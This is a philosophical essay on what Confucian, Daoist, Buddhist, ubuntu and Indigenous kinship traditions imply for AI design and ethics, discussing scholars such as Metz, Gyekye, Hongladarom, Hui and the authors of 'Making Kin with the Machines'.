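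The emphasis on roles also creates a difficulty within the theory, because the *he*/*tong* distinction protects disagreement within a role much better than disagreement about the role. Yan Ying's minister may criticise the duke's plan, but he doesn't question whether there should be a duke. Wong says an unprincipled compromise is bad because it suppresses people's proper roles. But if a wife's proper role is to take orders from her husband, as Dong thought, then her refusal causes disharmony and her silence restores harmony.

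Wong argues that Confucians do not put the community above the individual, because they draw no sharp line between the two. This may not help a dissenter. For example, a woman whose family wants her to give up her share of the land needs such a line to say that what is good for the family is not good for her.

Some Confucian writers are also more relaxed than liberals about who should govern. In *The Rule of Virtue*, Lan, Zhu and Liu (2021) use Confucian ethics to ask Western critics of technocracy, or rule by technical experts, to reconsider. Confucian ethics does give people grounds to criticise bad rulers, because it demands that rulers be virtuous. But outsiders can't easily check a ruler's virtue, and checking the motives of a company whose model advises millions of people would be no easier.

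So the texts do not equate harmony with obedience, but they give a dissenter little protection against a ruler who equates the two. Anyone who wants to build harmony into an AI system therefore has to add, from another source, the premise that people must be able to object safely, including to their own roles. Suppose an employer installs an assistant to reduce conflict at work, and an employee asks it for help with a complaint about her manager. The assistant would serve harmony in Confucius's sense by helping her state the complaint clearly and fairly, but it would serve the manager if it steered her towards an apology she doesn't owe.

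### The gardener and the well-sweep

Daoist writers were more suspicious of roles and rites, and also of tools. The *Zhuangzi*, a collection of stories and arguments mostly from the fourth to second centuries BCE, tells how Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his garden. The man climbs down into a well, fills a jar, carries it up and pours it out, with great effort and little result. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a pole with a weight at one end that can water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener is angry for a moment, then laughs. He says his teacher told him that people with machines will have machine business, and people with machine business will get machine hearts. Such a heart loses its simplicity, and then the Way no longer supports it. He says he knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

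He objects to what machines do to people's minds. The well-sweep works, but he thinks anyone who uses it will start to see everything as a problem of getting more for less effort. The same worry applies to a student who asks an AI assistant to summarize every book and comes to see reading as a slow way to get summaries. To base an AI design on this story, we would have to assume that machines do have this effect, which is a question for psychologists. We would also have to assume that simplicity is worth more than ninety-nine extra plots of vegetables, and a hungry village might disagree with that.

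The *Zhuangzi* doesn't clearly endorse the gardener. When Zigong reports the meeting, Confucius replies that the man understands one thing but not a second, and looks after what is inside him while neglecting what is outside. In a different chapter, a speaker even holds up the well-sweep as a model. It goes down when people pull it and up when they let go, and nobody blames it because it doesn't pull them. An app that sends notifications to bring its users back would have trouble meeting that standard.

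The Daoist ideal of action is *wu wei*, literally "non-action", which in practice means acting without forcing. The favourite example is Cook Ding, who cuts up oxen by guiding his knife through the gaps between the joints and hasn't needed to sharpen it for nineteen years. He is extremely active and uses a tool, and he succeeds because he follows the ox's natural structure.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number that its designers define. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) asks when such systems should favour minimal, non-coercive interventions in the spirit of *wu wei*, with rewards for low-impact, reversible actions that still achieve the goal. Ghasemi and Crowley present this as an open question and have not built such a system.

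The proposal is sensible, but *wu wei* supports it less than it seems to. Cook Ding's butchering of an ox is the standard example of not forcing things, yet it is neither low-impact nor reversible. A system could also take small, reversible steps that force the situation every time, such as a thermostat that two people in an office keep resetting. To get from *wu wei* to reversible actions, we need the premise that a machine often can't tell which actions suit a situation, and should therefore avoid those that nobody can undo. That is a good argument, but it rests on the machine's ignorance, and a cautious engineer who had never heard of Daoism could accept it. The gardener would probably still object that a system rewarded for restraint has a machine heart.

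In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui draws on Chinese thought to argue more generally that technology has no single, culture-free meaning. All peoples make tools, but a people's cosmology shapes what their tools are for and how they fit into a good life. Hui calls this "cosmotechnics", the joining of a cosmic order and a moral order through technical activity. Zigong and the gardener, for example, agree about how the well-sweep works but disagree about what sort of thing it is.

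Hui's claim would imply that there could be several kinds of AI with different purposes, rather than one kind with local settings, but not that they already exist. Developers in China and the United States train broadly similar models on similar chips and compare them on many of the same tests. This fits Hui's view that modern technology has largely displaced older Chinese ways of relating tools to the Way, and he wants people to reinvent those ways. But anyone who builds on his work must also argue that a different cosmology would lead engineers to build different machines, and that the results would be better.

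### No-self and unlimited care

Buddhists explain people in terms of causes. According to the doctrine of dependent origination, everything arises from conditions and ceases when those conditions cease, so nothing exists independently. The doctrine of no-self applies this to human beings. A person is a changing bundle of processes, with no permanent self that owns them. Buddhists sort these processes into five "aggregates": body, feeling, perception, mental formations (such as habits and intentions) and consciousness. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena compares a person to a chariot. "Chariot" is a convenient name for wheels, an axle, a frame and other parts working together, not for any one of those parts or for something additional.

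These ideas attract people who think about artificial minds. In *A Buddhist Contribution to Artificial Intelligence?*, Duckworth (2020) sees a useful resource in a theory of how a mind develops without an inner owner or agent. A volume from CamTech (2025), a Cambodian university, offers the ideas of interdependence and no-self as a corrective to a debate on AI ethics dominated by Western philosophy.

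Interdependence alone doesn't give anyone a reason to be kind. A fraudster, for example, depends on trusting customers. Buddhists usually add a partly psychological claim, that belief in a separate self feeds craving and selfishness, so people who see through it become more compassionate. The eighth-century Indian monk Shantideva also gave a moral argument. He reasoned that if there are no selves, suffering has no owner, so I have no special reason to prevent mine before yours, and we should relieve suffering simply because it is suffering. This assumes that suffering is bad even when it belongs to nobody. A sceptic who rejects that assumption could accept that there are no selves and conclude that there is no special reason to relieve anyone's suffering.

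In *The ethics of AI and robotics* (2020), the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom applies Buddhist ethics to AI through an ideal he calls machine enlightenment, which combines technical and ethical excellence. In a podcast interview for The Good Robot, *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), he explains that the term is a metaphor and that he doesn't expect machines to become conscious any time soon. Buddhists organise their conduct around enlightenment even though few will reach it in one lifetime, and he says designers should likewise aim for a perfectly good technology and treat rules as steps towards it.

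Asked whether such principles could become a set of rules, he says that a Buddhist code for AI would not look very different from European guidelines and would include privacy, transparency and accountability. He thinks Buddhism would add substance by paying more attention to inclusion and inequality. The similarity may be good news, because Buddhism denies the self, and this suggests that people can agree on issues such as facial recognition even if they disagree about metaphysics.

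Hongladarom (2024), in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, criticises existing AI guidelines for listing principles without a theory to explain why they belong there. The Thai guideline, for example, puts national economic competitiveness first, and a Chinese one includes harmony. His proposed theory starts from the observation that all sentient beings want to be happy and avoid suffering. In this theory, suffering comes from misunderstanding reality, and people can end it by realising that things have no fixed inner nature. Since all cultures share one reality, he argues, an ethics based on a correct understanding of it could be common ground for all of them.

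But people who share a world can still disagree about how to describe it, and Confucians and Christians also think their ethics fits reality. Hongladarom partly anticipates this objection and says that the common ground need not use Buddhist language, as long as it includes the premise that everyone wants to avoid suffering. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, could accept that premise too, although Hongladarom rejects utilitarianism for leaving meaning out of people's lives. So the theory can gain wide acceptance only by giving up what makes it distinctively Buddhist. And even if each of us wants to escape suffering, it doesn't follow that a company should care about everyone's suffering, unless we add Shantideva's premise or something like it.

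The Buddhist account makes a practical difference when people want things that are bad for them. For example, users of a video app might watch for three hours a night and report that they are satisfied. A developer who only wants to give people what they want would see no problem, but a Buddhist developer would object because the app feeds craving, which Buddhists regard as a cause of suffering even while it is being satisfied.

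Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, go furthest from doctrine to design, because they change the definition of intelligence. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Every agent, from a bacterium upwards, works to close the gap between its present state and a better one. They call this gap "stress" and use the word to translate *duhkha*, the Buddhist term for suffering.
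2. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.
3. Agents differ in how far their goals can reach. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while a human being can work for something that will happen after her death. Doctor and colleagues call this reach a cognitive light cone.
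4. An agent that takes on the stress of others as well as its own has a wider reach.
5. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, so the goal has no limit in space or time. The vow can therefore serve as a design principle for more intelligent machines.

Taking the vow gives someone a wider goal but does not by itself make them better able to pursue it. Doctor and colleagues accept this, and draw separate cones for what an agent cares about and what it can physically reach. They also suggest that care supplies a drive that a mere wish for knowledge would lack, and that this drive may be necessary for very advanced intelligence. That is a hypothesis about how minds develop. An engineer can easily write the vow into a model's instructions, but experiments are needed to show whether this improves the model's abilities or conduct.

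A second gap is that wide concern need not be kind. In Doctor and colleagues' framework, agents care about whatever they spend energy trying to change, for better or worse. The researchers recognize this problem and consider someone who vows to subjugate everyone in the universe for his own pleasure. They argue that his goals are still narrow, because one person's wishes are few and predictable. They also discuss Mara, the tempter in Buddhist scripture, who wants nothing for himself and tries to prevent every being from awakening. They reply that Mara only maintains the status quo, which takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone to flourish.

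This argument works against a lazy Mara, but an inventive one would study every being to find new ways of making it miserable, and would need as much knowledge as a bodhisattva. The two don't differ in breadth of care, so the design principle needs a separate premise that the agent should want what is good for others, and an account of what is good for them. For example, a machine that treated all distress as a problem to remove might try to talk a widow out of her grief.

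Doctor and colleagues suggest that what humans owe to unfamiliar beings, including artificial ones, should depend on how much care those beings can show for others, now or potentially. Goodman (2020), in *Machine Learning, Plant Learning, and the Destabilization of Buddhist Psychology*, starts from the more traditional view that Buddhist ethics aims to relieve the suffering of all sentient beings. The two views can disagree about a helpful machine that feels nothing, which might have a strong claim on us under the first and none under the second. They also disagree about a frightened animal that cares only for itself, whose claim is strong on Goodman's view but weak on the other.

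Another dispute is whether an artificial mind could be both sentient and selfless. Buddhistdoor's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* reports the argument of James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, that self-awareness arises only together with craving and the illusion of a self, so a sentient AI would have to begin deluded, as people do. If Hughes is right, engineers can't create a conscious bodhisattva by leaving out the ego. They would get either an unconscious tool or another being that suffers. Lacking a self also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will be safe, since Buddhists think that humans have no self either, and humans do plenty of harm.

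### Who bears rights and responsibility?

If there are no selves, there may seem to be nobody who can hold rights or be blamed. A company whose product has injured someone could use this argument to avoid responsibility.

Buddhists usually answer that persons are real in the way that chariots are. A chariot is nothing over and above its parts, but people can still own or steal one. Buddhist monastic rules have always assigned offences to particular monks and considered their intentions, so belief in no-self evidently didn't stop Buddhists from holding people responsible. In an example Nagasena gives King Milinda, a man leaves a lamp burning, the flame catches the thatch, and the fire destroys a village. The man protests that the lamp's flame was not the fire that burned the houses. The king finds him guilty anyway, because the second fire came from the first. By this reasoning, a developer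 could not escape blame by pointing out that the model has been updated three times since its release.

Causal continuity is enough for responsibility to persist, but it doesn't determine how to divide that responsibility among the people involved. Under dependent origination, a harmful answer arises from the actions of the developer, the writers of the training text, the business that installed the assistant, the user, and the people who built the power station, and each can blame the others. To single out the developer, we need premises about who knew of the danger, who intended what and who could have prevented it. Buddhist ethics has long emphasised intention, but intention is hard to identify in a company of several thousand people.

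Rights are harder to reconcile with the doctrine of no-self. A person who exists only by convention can hold a legal right, just as a corporation can. But a right is also supposed to protect its holder even when breaking it would benefit others more. The usual justification is that each person has a separate life, so gains to some don't make up for losses to another. Shantideva's argument that suffering has no owner undermines this justification, making it harder to explain why an AI system shouldn't expose one patient's medical records to spare five strangers some pain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who reached a similar view of the self through Western arguments, also thought it made the boundaries between lives matter less. Buddhists can defend the patient's privacy on other grounds, such as the harm that follows when nobody trusts a doctor. Hongladarom includes privacy in his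 code for AI, but not because of the doctrine of no-self.

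## What does ubuntu imply for AI?

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea. The word means roughly "humanness" in the Nguni languages of South Africa, and people usually explain it with the maxim "a person is a person through other people". In a chapter of Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz distinguishes two senses of the maxim. Descriptively, it means that who someone is depends on a community, which is a version of the social claim. Prescriptively, it makes the moral claim that everyone ought to become a good human being by supporting others.

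### Can someone fail to be a person?

In 1984 the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended a strong form of relational personhood. Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, quotes his view that the community defines someone as a person, whereas Western thinkers look to a fixed quality such as rationality, will or memory. The title of Sabelo Mhlambi's 2020 paper on ubuntu and AI, *From Rationality to Relationality*, makes much the same contrast. For Menkiti, people become persons by carrying out the obligations of their place in communal life, not just by being born human, and personhood is "something at which individuals could fail".

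Menkiti's evidence included language and funerals. English speakers can call a newborn "it", and African communities mourn an old person with much more ritual than a child. Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, rejects both arguments. The Akan language uses the same pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog, so by Menkiti's reasoning the old man would not be a person either. Akan people hold back their grief for a child partly because they fear that too much mourning will make the mother infertile, and old people who achieved little may also get a simple funeral.

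Akan speakers say of a cruel or selfish man that he "is not a person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* also mentions a corresponding compliment from Kenneth Kaunda, the former president of Zambia, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". Gyekye takes such remarks as moral judgements about someone who is already a person, since nobody expects kindness from something that isn't a person, such as a tree. In his view, people who fail to win social status are still persons. *Communitarianism in African Thought* similarly argues that Menkiti confuses the fact of being a person with the quality of the person.

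If Menkiti used "person" only as a title for moral achievement, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Their dispute matters when protection depends on that title. A hospital's AI system should not rank a newborn baby or a man with severe dementia below their nurses because they can't carry out communal obligations. A designer who adopts Menkiti's account therefore also needs to assume that people who fail at personhood lose praise but keep their protection.

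Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. The community only partly shapes people, because they also have a will and a capacity for moral judgement. The community nurtures these but doesn't create them, and people can use them to question or reject what they learned. Gyekye's evidence is that communal values change, and individuals must have changed them. He accepts individual rights but gives duties priority, and he thinks a community may occasionally override a right to protect its own good. Many duties have no matching right. We should help someone in distress because of her situation, whether or not she has a right to our help. By this reasoning, a company that runs an AI system may owe its users more than they are entitled to demand.

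### From a maxim to a principle

Metz wanted a principle precise enough to compete with Western moral theories. In an article first published in 2007, he looked for one that would explain twelve moral judgements. He thinks Africans and Westerners share six of them, such as the judgement that killing innocent people for money is wrong. The other six are more common in Africa, though he stresses that these are tendencies. They count it as at least somewhat wrong to:

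- make policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus;
- punish mainly for retribution instead of reconciliation;
- create wealth mainly through competition;
- distribute wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need;
- ignore other people and communal norms;
- fail to marry and have children.

Metz illustrates the fifth with a report about a convent. After their chores and prayers, the German nuns often knitted or sewed while the African nuns talked. Each group thought the other morally lacking.

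Metz then tests six readings of ubuntu against these judgements. Respect for human life doesn't explain why a lie is wrong when it puts no life at risk. A duty to promote welfare could permit secret theft if the theft did enough good. Many writers read ubuntu as a call to perfect oneself through relationships, but Metz objects that this gives the wrong reason for helping others, because we should help them for their own sake. He prefers the reading that people should produce harmony and reduce discord.

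Metz's exact principle is that an action is right "just insofar as it promotes shared identity among people grounded on good-will". It is wrong to the extent that it fails to do so and tends to encourage division and ill-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", accept one another as members, and work together towards common ends. They have goodwill when they care about one another and help for the other person's sake. Metz thinks the best relationships need both. Members of the party that enforced apartheid shared an identity, but that was no reason to promote the party. Two strangers in separate rooms who pressed buttons to bring each other meals would have goodwill but no sense of "we".

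The word "promotes" is a problem because it can imply that harmony should be maximised, and sacrificing one person may produce more of it. For example, an AI moderator on a neighbourhood forum might calm everyone down by banning the one resident who keeps complaining about the water. Metz saw this problem and suggested prohibiting the use of division and ill-will as means to harmony.

His later version relies on dignity. Oyowe (2013) quotes Metz's view that people have dignity because they are capable of identity and solidarity with others, whether or not they exercise that capacity. A prisoner in solitary confinement therefore keeps his dignity even though he is cut off from any community. By 2022 Metz had rewritten the principle so that an act is right if and only if it respects individuals for their capacity to take part in harmonious relationships. Under this principle, the moderator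 would have to treat the complaining resident as someone the neighbours could still work with, and banning him for their comfort would be hard to justify.

### Why AI should not maximise utility

In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz argues against programming machines to be utilitarian, which would mean producing the greatest total well-being. He regards the machines as tools, so he assigns the duties to their makers. He describes four kinds of case in which he thinks a utilitarian machine would do wrong.

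| Value at stake | Case | What would maximise well-being | What Metz defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | A self-driving car can get two dying passengers to hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian | Running over the pedestrian | Sparing the pedestrian |
| Rights of a people | Foreign powers enslave a small people to mine minerals, and an automated weapon could help either side | Helping the foreign powers, if enough people gain | Helping the small people |
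| Family first | A household robot can save the owner's old, sick mother or a young, healthy visitor | Probably saving the visitor | Saving the mother |
| Self-sacrifice | A care robot can save its owner or the owner's sickly child from a fire | Saving the owner, if that does slightly more good | Letting the owner put the child first |

Metz bases these verdicts on values he finds widespread in African thought, not on his harmony principle. He acknowledges that Kantians, who base ethics on respect for autonomy, could accept the arguments from dignity and self-sacrifice. The other two arguments are therefore more distinctive, although the enslaved people hardly need a group right, since enslavement already wrongs each of them. A group right would matter more if every speaker of a small language freely sold voice recordings to a company, and the community as a whole lost control of how others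 used its language.

Putting family first makes sense for a robot that belongs to a household, but much less for a system that allocates public housing. Metz says that officials who use government resources to benefit their families act unjustly. In his hospital example, which falls between these cases, a doctor programs a robot nurse to look after her long-standing patient, even when another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs. If every doctor did this, a patient's care would depend partly on whose robot was nearby. Designers would need a rule for when a professional role limits loyalty.

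A utilitarian could also reply that cars with a strict rule against killing bystanders would do more good in the long run, because people would trust them. Metz sets rule-based utilitarianism aside in this chapter, though he believes many of his objections would apply to it.

### Trust between people who use a machine

Metz's cases concern what a machine should do in an emergency. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, focus more on how people build one. They draw on earlier work on ubuntu and AI, including Abeba Birhane's 2021 article on algorithmic injustice. They argue that trust is a moral relationship in which each side accepts some vulnerability and takes on obligations, and they reject the common assumption that trustworthiness is a property engineers can build into a system and inspectors can certify. On this view, a patient who relies on an AI diagnosis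 is really trusting the doctors, developers and officials behind it. She may also have good reason to distrust a system that has passed every audit if similar institutions have treated her badly before.

They propose four principles. Communitarianism means designing for the good of the whole community and involving its members throughout. Respect for others means respecting everyone's dignity, however limited their ability to reason. Integrity means doing what is right even when no law requires it. Design publicity means explaining openly what a system is for and why its developers built it as they did.

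Amugongo and colleagues' medical example is software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would help to set its goals, choose the data and decide what counts as a useful explanation. Patients could control later uses of their records without losing access to care. Testers would check whether anyone could use the advice to coerce patients and whether it served some groups badly. If a bad recommendation injured a patient, the people responsible would have to admit the failure, investigate it and try to repair the relationship. In education, Amugongo and colleagues support an AI tutor that works in local languages and doesn't shame pupils for mistakes. They reject one meant to replace teachers, because pupils' relationships with teachers are part of what education is for.

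Developers with no interest in ubuntu already use several of these methods, such as joint design workshops. The duty to repair a damaged relationship is more distinctive, because a company can pay compensation without repairing it. Mutual vulnerability is harder to apply. A patient risks her health, but the developer may risk very little unless the hospital can end the contract or a court can award damages. Amugongo and colleagues recognise such differences in power. They also acknowledge that they do not yet have measures for evaluating trust, and they illustrate their approach with scenarios rather than testing it on a working system.

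### A loan application

Credit scoring shows how a relational test can find a problem that a test of individual fairness misses. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. In a hypothetical case, two applicants in Durban each earn 15,000 rand a month and have 2,000 left after their regular spending. One spends 4,000 on restaurants and a gym, while the other sends 4,000 to her mother, and the lender's model gives them the same low score. A common test of individual fairness requires similar scores for people who are similar in the respects that predict repayment, whatever their race or sex. The model passes this test if the two applicants are equally likely to repay.

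A relational test also covers how the score affects people's relationships. The model treats the two applicants alike. The first can improve his score by cooking at home, but the model also rewards the second with a better score if she abandons her mother, to whom she has a duty.

Some of this may be a problem of missing data. Perhaps her relatives would help her in a bad month, and she has never missed a payment to her neighbours' savings club. A model with those facts might predict more accurately, and any competent lender would want them. But the relational objection would still apply even if the predictions were perfect, because she would still benefit from cutting off her mother.

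More data about relationships could also make things worse. Suppose the lender lowers people's scores when their friends miss payments. That may improve its predictions, but it also gives people a reason to drop poorer friends. On Metz's account, such a system encourages division even though it uses information about social ties.

The lender's motives matter as well. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* argues that companies' drive for profit threatens both relationality and human dignity. A lender that earned most of its money from late fees would profit when its customers fell behind on payments, so it would have a motive to act without goodwill, even if it scored them impartially.

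This doesn't mean the lender should approve every loan, since a debt that the daughter couldn't repay would hurt her and her mother. The lender could ignore family support when calculating the score and offer a smaller loan, but if more borrowers then defaulted, somebody would have to cover the losses. Metz's principle doesn't settle how much other customers should pay to protect her tie to her mother.

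### Who speaks for the community?

If the lender accepts a reference from the treasurer of the savings club, it recognises the applicant's standing among her neighbours but also gives the treasurer power over her. He might refuse to vouch for a woman who has left her husband. To protect her, the lender needs a test of individual fairness as well as one that recognises her standing. Under the fairness test, the lender would check whether her marriage has anything to do with repayment.

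This is a version of the worry that the community absorbs the individual. Oyowe gives the example of a gay person in a community that regards homosexuality as a threat to its harmony. If the right to sexual freedom prevails, harmony no longer seems to be the fundamental value, but if harmony prevails, the theory sacrifices the individual.

Metz's definition of harmony partly answers this objection, because a community that drives out its gay members shows them ill-will and so isn't protecting harmony in his sense. But relatives who press a woman to marry may sincerely wish her well, and the duty to marry and have children is one of the twelve judgements Metz used to test his theory. Metz says that African values don't forbid nonconformity and give communal norms only some weight. Even so, an assistant built on the 2007 principle might treat the woman's wish to stay single as something she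 has to justify.

The later version gives her more protection. Metz adds that relationships are valuable partly because people "come together, and stay together, of their own accord". Oyowe replies that the theory then relies on freedom of choice for much of what community was supposed to provide, which makes it more liberal than communitarian. Metz answers that communal relationships require much more than free choice, since people can choose freely without caring about anyone else.

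Oyowe is probably right that the later theory depends on a commitment to freedom, but that commitment need not come from outside Africa. Gyekye cites an Akan maxim, "all persons are children of God; no one is a child of the earth", as a possible basis for individual dignity and rights. But he doesn't specify when a community may override a right, which the woman might want to know before trusting an assistant designed on his principles.

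### Is ubuntu too vague or out of date?

Critics also complain that ubuntu is vague. Metz agrees that a bare call for harmony is too vague, and he defines identity and goodwill to make it more precise. But he leaves several questions open, including whether people may promote harmony among strangers at the expense of their own families. Two engineers could both accept his principle and still disagree about whether an AI assistant should help a user get his cousin a job. Amugongo and colleagues respond to the complaint with practical steps for each stage of development. These steps clarify whom to consult, but not what to do when those people disagree.

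Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi have claimed that ubuntu has had its day. One reason to think so is that it suits villages where people know one another and can talk until they agree. The millions of users of a chat assistant do not form such a community. Defenders can reply that modern institutions have used the idea. Metz notes that people usually credit ubuntu with helping to inspire South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with political crimes of the apartheid era. He also notes that judges of the country's Constitutional Court found the death penalty incompatible with ubuntu. And he discusses the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's proposal for a democracy in which elected representatives would belong to no party and would seek consensus on every law.

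These examples show that ubuntu can guide institutions much larger than a village, but not that most South Africans live by it. A company would need evidence of that before claiming to represent its users' values. The principle could be sound even if few people followed it.

### People, animals and rivers

Metz's 2007 principle is about harmony "among people". If the woman with the riverside land applied it, she would have to consider her siblings and the neighbours downstream, who might lose water to the data centre. The river would matter only through its effects on them.

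Other African ideas extend moral weight to more things. In his chapter on AI, Metz describes a traditional belief in vital force, an invisible energy that comes from God and runs through everything in the universe. This belief could give a river moral weight, though less than a person's, because human beings have more vital force than anything else we can perceive. Read literally, it would also give the data centre a little moral weight.

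Metz chose to make his own theory secular, so it does not rely on vital force. Flikschuh (2025) challenges this choice in *How not to ground an African moral theory*. Metz holds that moral conclusions don't follow from claims about what exists, yet he derives people's moral status from their properties. Flikschuh asks whether he is rejecting all metaphysical foundations or only African ones. Her question matters because a theory without vital force or spirits has fewer ways to include the river.

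His 2022 formulation does include some animals, since it counts beings that people can befriend as well as beings that can be friendly themselves. A dog clearly qualifies, but a river probably doesn't unless a being that people can befriend lives in it. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* describes a more communalist view, on which social and cultural criteria determine an individual's status. If those criteria also applied to non-humans, a community could grant a river membership, and could presumably withdraw it later, for example if a developer offered enough money.

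### Ubuntu in South African newspapers

In 2026, writers in the South African press presented ubuntu as a guide for AI policy. In the Sunday Times in January, Msubo, who has written a book on AI ethics, called it "a moral operating system". He pointed out that AI already helps to decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and warned that a system trained only on foreign data would misunderstand local conditions. In September, the law candidate Thabiso Bob Mbuyisa argued in the Mail & Guardian's *Ubuntu must guide artificial intelligence before artificial intelligence guides us* that ubuntu should provide the framework for designing, governing and evaluating AI. He argued that technology built without attention to apartheid's legacy could deepen the country's inequality.

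Mbuyisa mostly asks for things that regulators elsewhere would find familiar, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. He goes further by saying that communities affected by AI should have a meaningful voice in designing and evaluating it. Msubo likewise trusts a community to judge people's potential better than a model can. Neighbours who have watched the daughter support her mother for ten years may be able to do that, but one of them is the treasurer, whose disapproval of her divorce may bias his judgement.

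## What do Indigenous ideas of kinship imply for AI?

Metz's theory of ubuntu extends to dogs but probably not to rivers. Some other peoples have long counted rivers, plants or stones among their relatives, and a few of their members now ask whether machines could be relatives too. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), by four Indigenous scholars and artists, replies to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab. Ito had warned against treating people as tools, but he still wanted AI to serve human well-being. The paper objects that this leaves humans at the centre. It suggests that a circle of relatives that already includes animals, winds and mountains might also include machines.

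"Making Kin with the Machines" contains three separate arguments, drawn from Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota thought. None is presented as the view of a whole people. They give different reasons for counting a made thing as kin, so a machine that counts as kin under one would not necessarily count under the others.

### Three arguments for kinship

Historian Noelani Arista starts from the Hawaiian story of Hāloa. The sky father Wākea and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani had a stillborn son, and kalo, or taro, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. A second son took his brother's name. People look after the plant as an elder brother, and it feeds them. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a paste of pounded kalo, is on the table.

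Arista suggests thinking of AI as "ʻĀIna", a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, and treating it like anything else that nourishes people. Her test is *pono*, a right balance that shows in the health of both land and people. Humans would have to care for AI and be willing to learn from it, and AI would have to sustain them in return. Arista thinks AI currently fails this test because people imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' wealth and *mana* (power or prestige).

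In the story, kalo is a brother because of who its parents were, and no AI system has such parents. Arista therefore has to assume, without support from the story, that whatever nourishes people can join the family on similar terms. If she is right, an AI system's membership depends on what it does, and one that drained a valley's streams to sell advertising would not qualify.

Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, starts from the grammar of his language, which divides everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate but a radio isn't, and certain toys become animate while a child is playing with them. Neither category is better, and things of both kinds belong to *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether the circle could include AI, Goulet began working out how to address one. It might be *nisîmis*, a younger brother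 or sister, or *nimis*, an older sister.

Goulet would accept an AI as kin, but he wouldn't treat all kin alike. He would treat a baby giraffe and his baby grandchild differently, as most people would. Like Wang Yangming, who felt for broken tiles but would still feed his parent before a stranger, Goulet sees no conflict between recognizing kin and ranking them. He expected many Cree people to reject the idea of AI as kin outright. When Pechawis raised it at a dinner party with guests from several Native nations, most of them rejected it. One later wrote to him that AI had already arrived as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

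Pechawis thinks people would owe future conscious machines an introduction to Cree language and culture, and perhaps even an invitation to ceremonies. In return, he hopes the machines wouldn't repeat their makers' mistakes. He fears powerful systems that work for governments and companies and act on the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. His argument is weakest in moving from learning a language to sharing its speakers' values, since a model fluent in Cree could still use it to write advertisements for payday loans.

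Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a machine is intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. In the cosmology she describes, breath and spirit come from a power called Tákuškaŋškaŋ. Humans can sometimes draw out the spirits in other things but can't create them, so an engineer couldn't give a machine a spirit, although the machine might already contain one. Stones, in this cosmology, are ancestors who see, know and want to help. Her grandfather says the stones he holds speak through him.

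For the human side of the relationship, Kite turns to the *huŋká*, a ceremony that makes two people relatives. Anyone who wants to go through it must provide presents and a feast, and should give all their possessions for the occasion. The ceremony is for human relatives, but Kite takes from it the rule that in all relationships, those who receive must also give.

Suppose someone uses a simple translation program on her phone to talk to her grandmother. Arista could welcome the program if it helped the family without harming the land. Pechawis's hopes for conscious machines hardly apply to it. Kite would be less interested in how well it translates than in what the phone is made of.

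### From the machine to the mine

Kite's argument also applies to mining. If stones can be relatives, and a computer is made partly of metals and minerals, then anyone who uses the computer already has a relationship with those materials. That relationship carries obligations, which began when the materials were mined and extend to the miners and the people who live nearby.

She develops this in a longer essay in Lewis (2020), *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, which grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi. The thirty-five people who accepted invitations were mostly Indigenous and were from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. The collection includes essays, fiction, artworks and software designs, and it rejects the idea of a single Indigenous perspective. One of its seven guidelines is that designers should apply a rule of doing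 no harm to every stage of an AI system's life, from the extraction of its materials and energy to their return to the earth.

Kite and her relatives compare building a computer with building a Lakota sweat lodge. The lodge needs sixteen willows, and whoever gathers them offers tobacco in exchange, as they would even when taking water. They think someone building a computer should likewise ask what the earth and the people at the mine are getting back. Kite suggests starting by paying the people fairly and repairing the land. She also wants machines that their owners can fix, and eventually ones that need no newly mined materials. She acknowledges that some of this is not yet possible, and that some would require technology companies to radically change how they work.

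Most of these demands don't depend on the Lakota premise that stones have spirits. Underpaying miners or poisoning their drinking water is wrong on almost any view. The premise matters when no human is worse off. If well-paid workers opened a mine in an uninhabited desert, reviewers who considered only harm to people might approve it, but Kite would still ask what the miners had given the desert in return.

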